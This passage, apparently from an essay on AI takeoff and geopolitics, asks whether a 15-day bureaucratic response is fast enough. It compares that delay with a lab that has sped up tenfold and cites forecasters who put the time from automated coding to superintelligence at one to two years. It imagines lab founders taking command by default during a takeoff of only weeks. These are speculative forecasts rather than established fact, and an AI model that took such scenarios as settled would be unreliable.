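Whether 15 days is quick enough depends on the speed of the takeoff. While officials argued for those 15 days, a lab whose research had become ten times faster would make 150 days of progress at the old pace. But the forecasters at the AI Futures Project mostly expect a slower process. The two whose estimates appear in their review put the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence at about one year and about two years. Beijing would then have time for several rounds of bureaucratic fighting with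 most of the takeoff still ahead. The rivals would be likely to miss the takeoff only if it lasted weeks. In that case the founders would be in command by default, at least until their host noticed.
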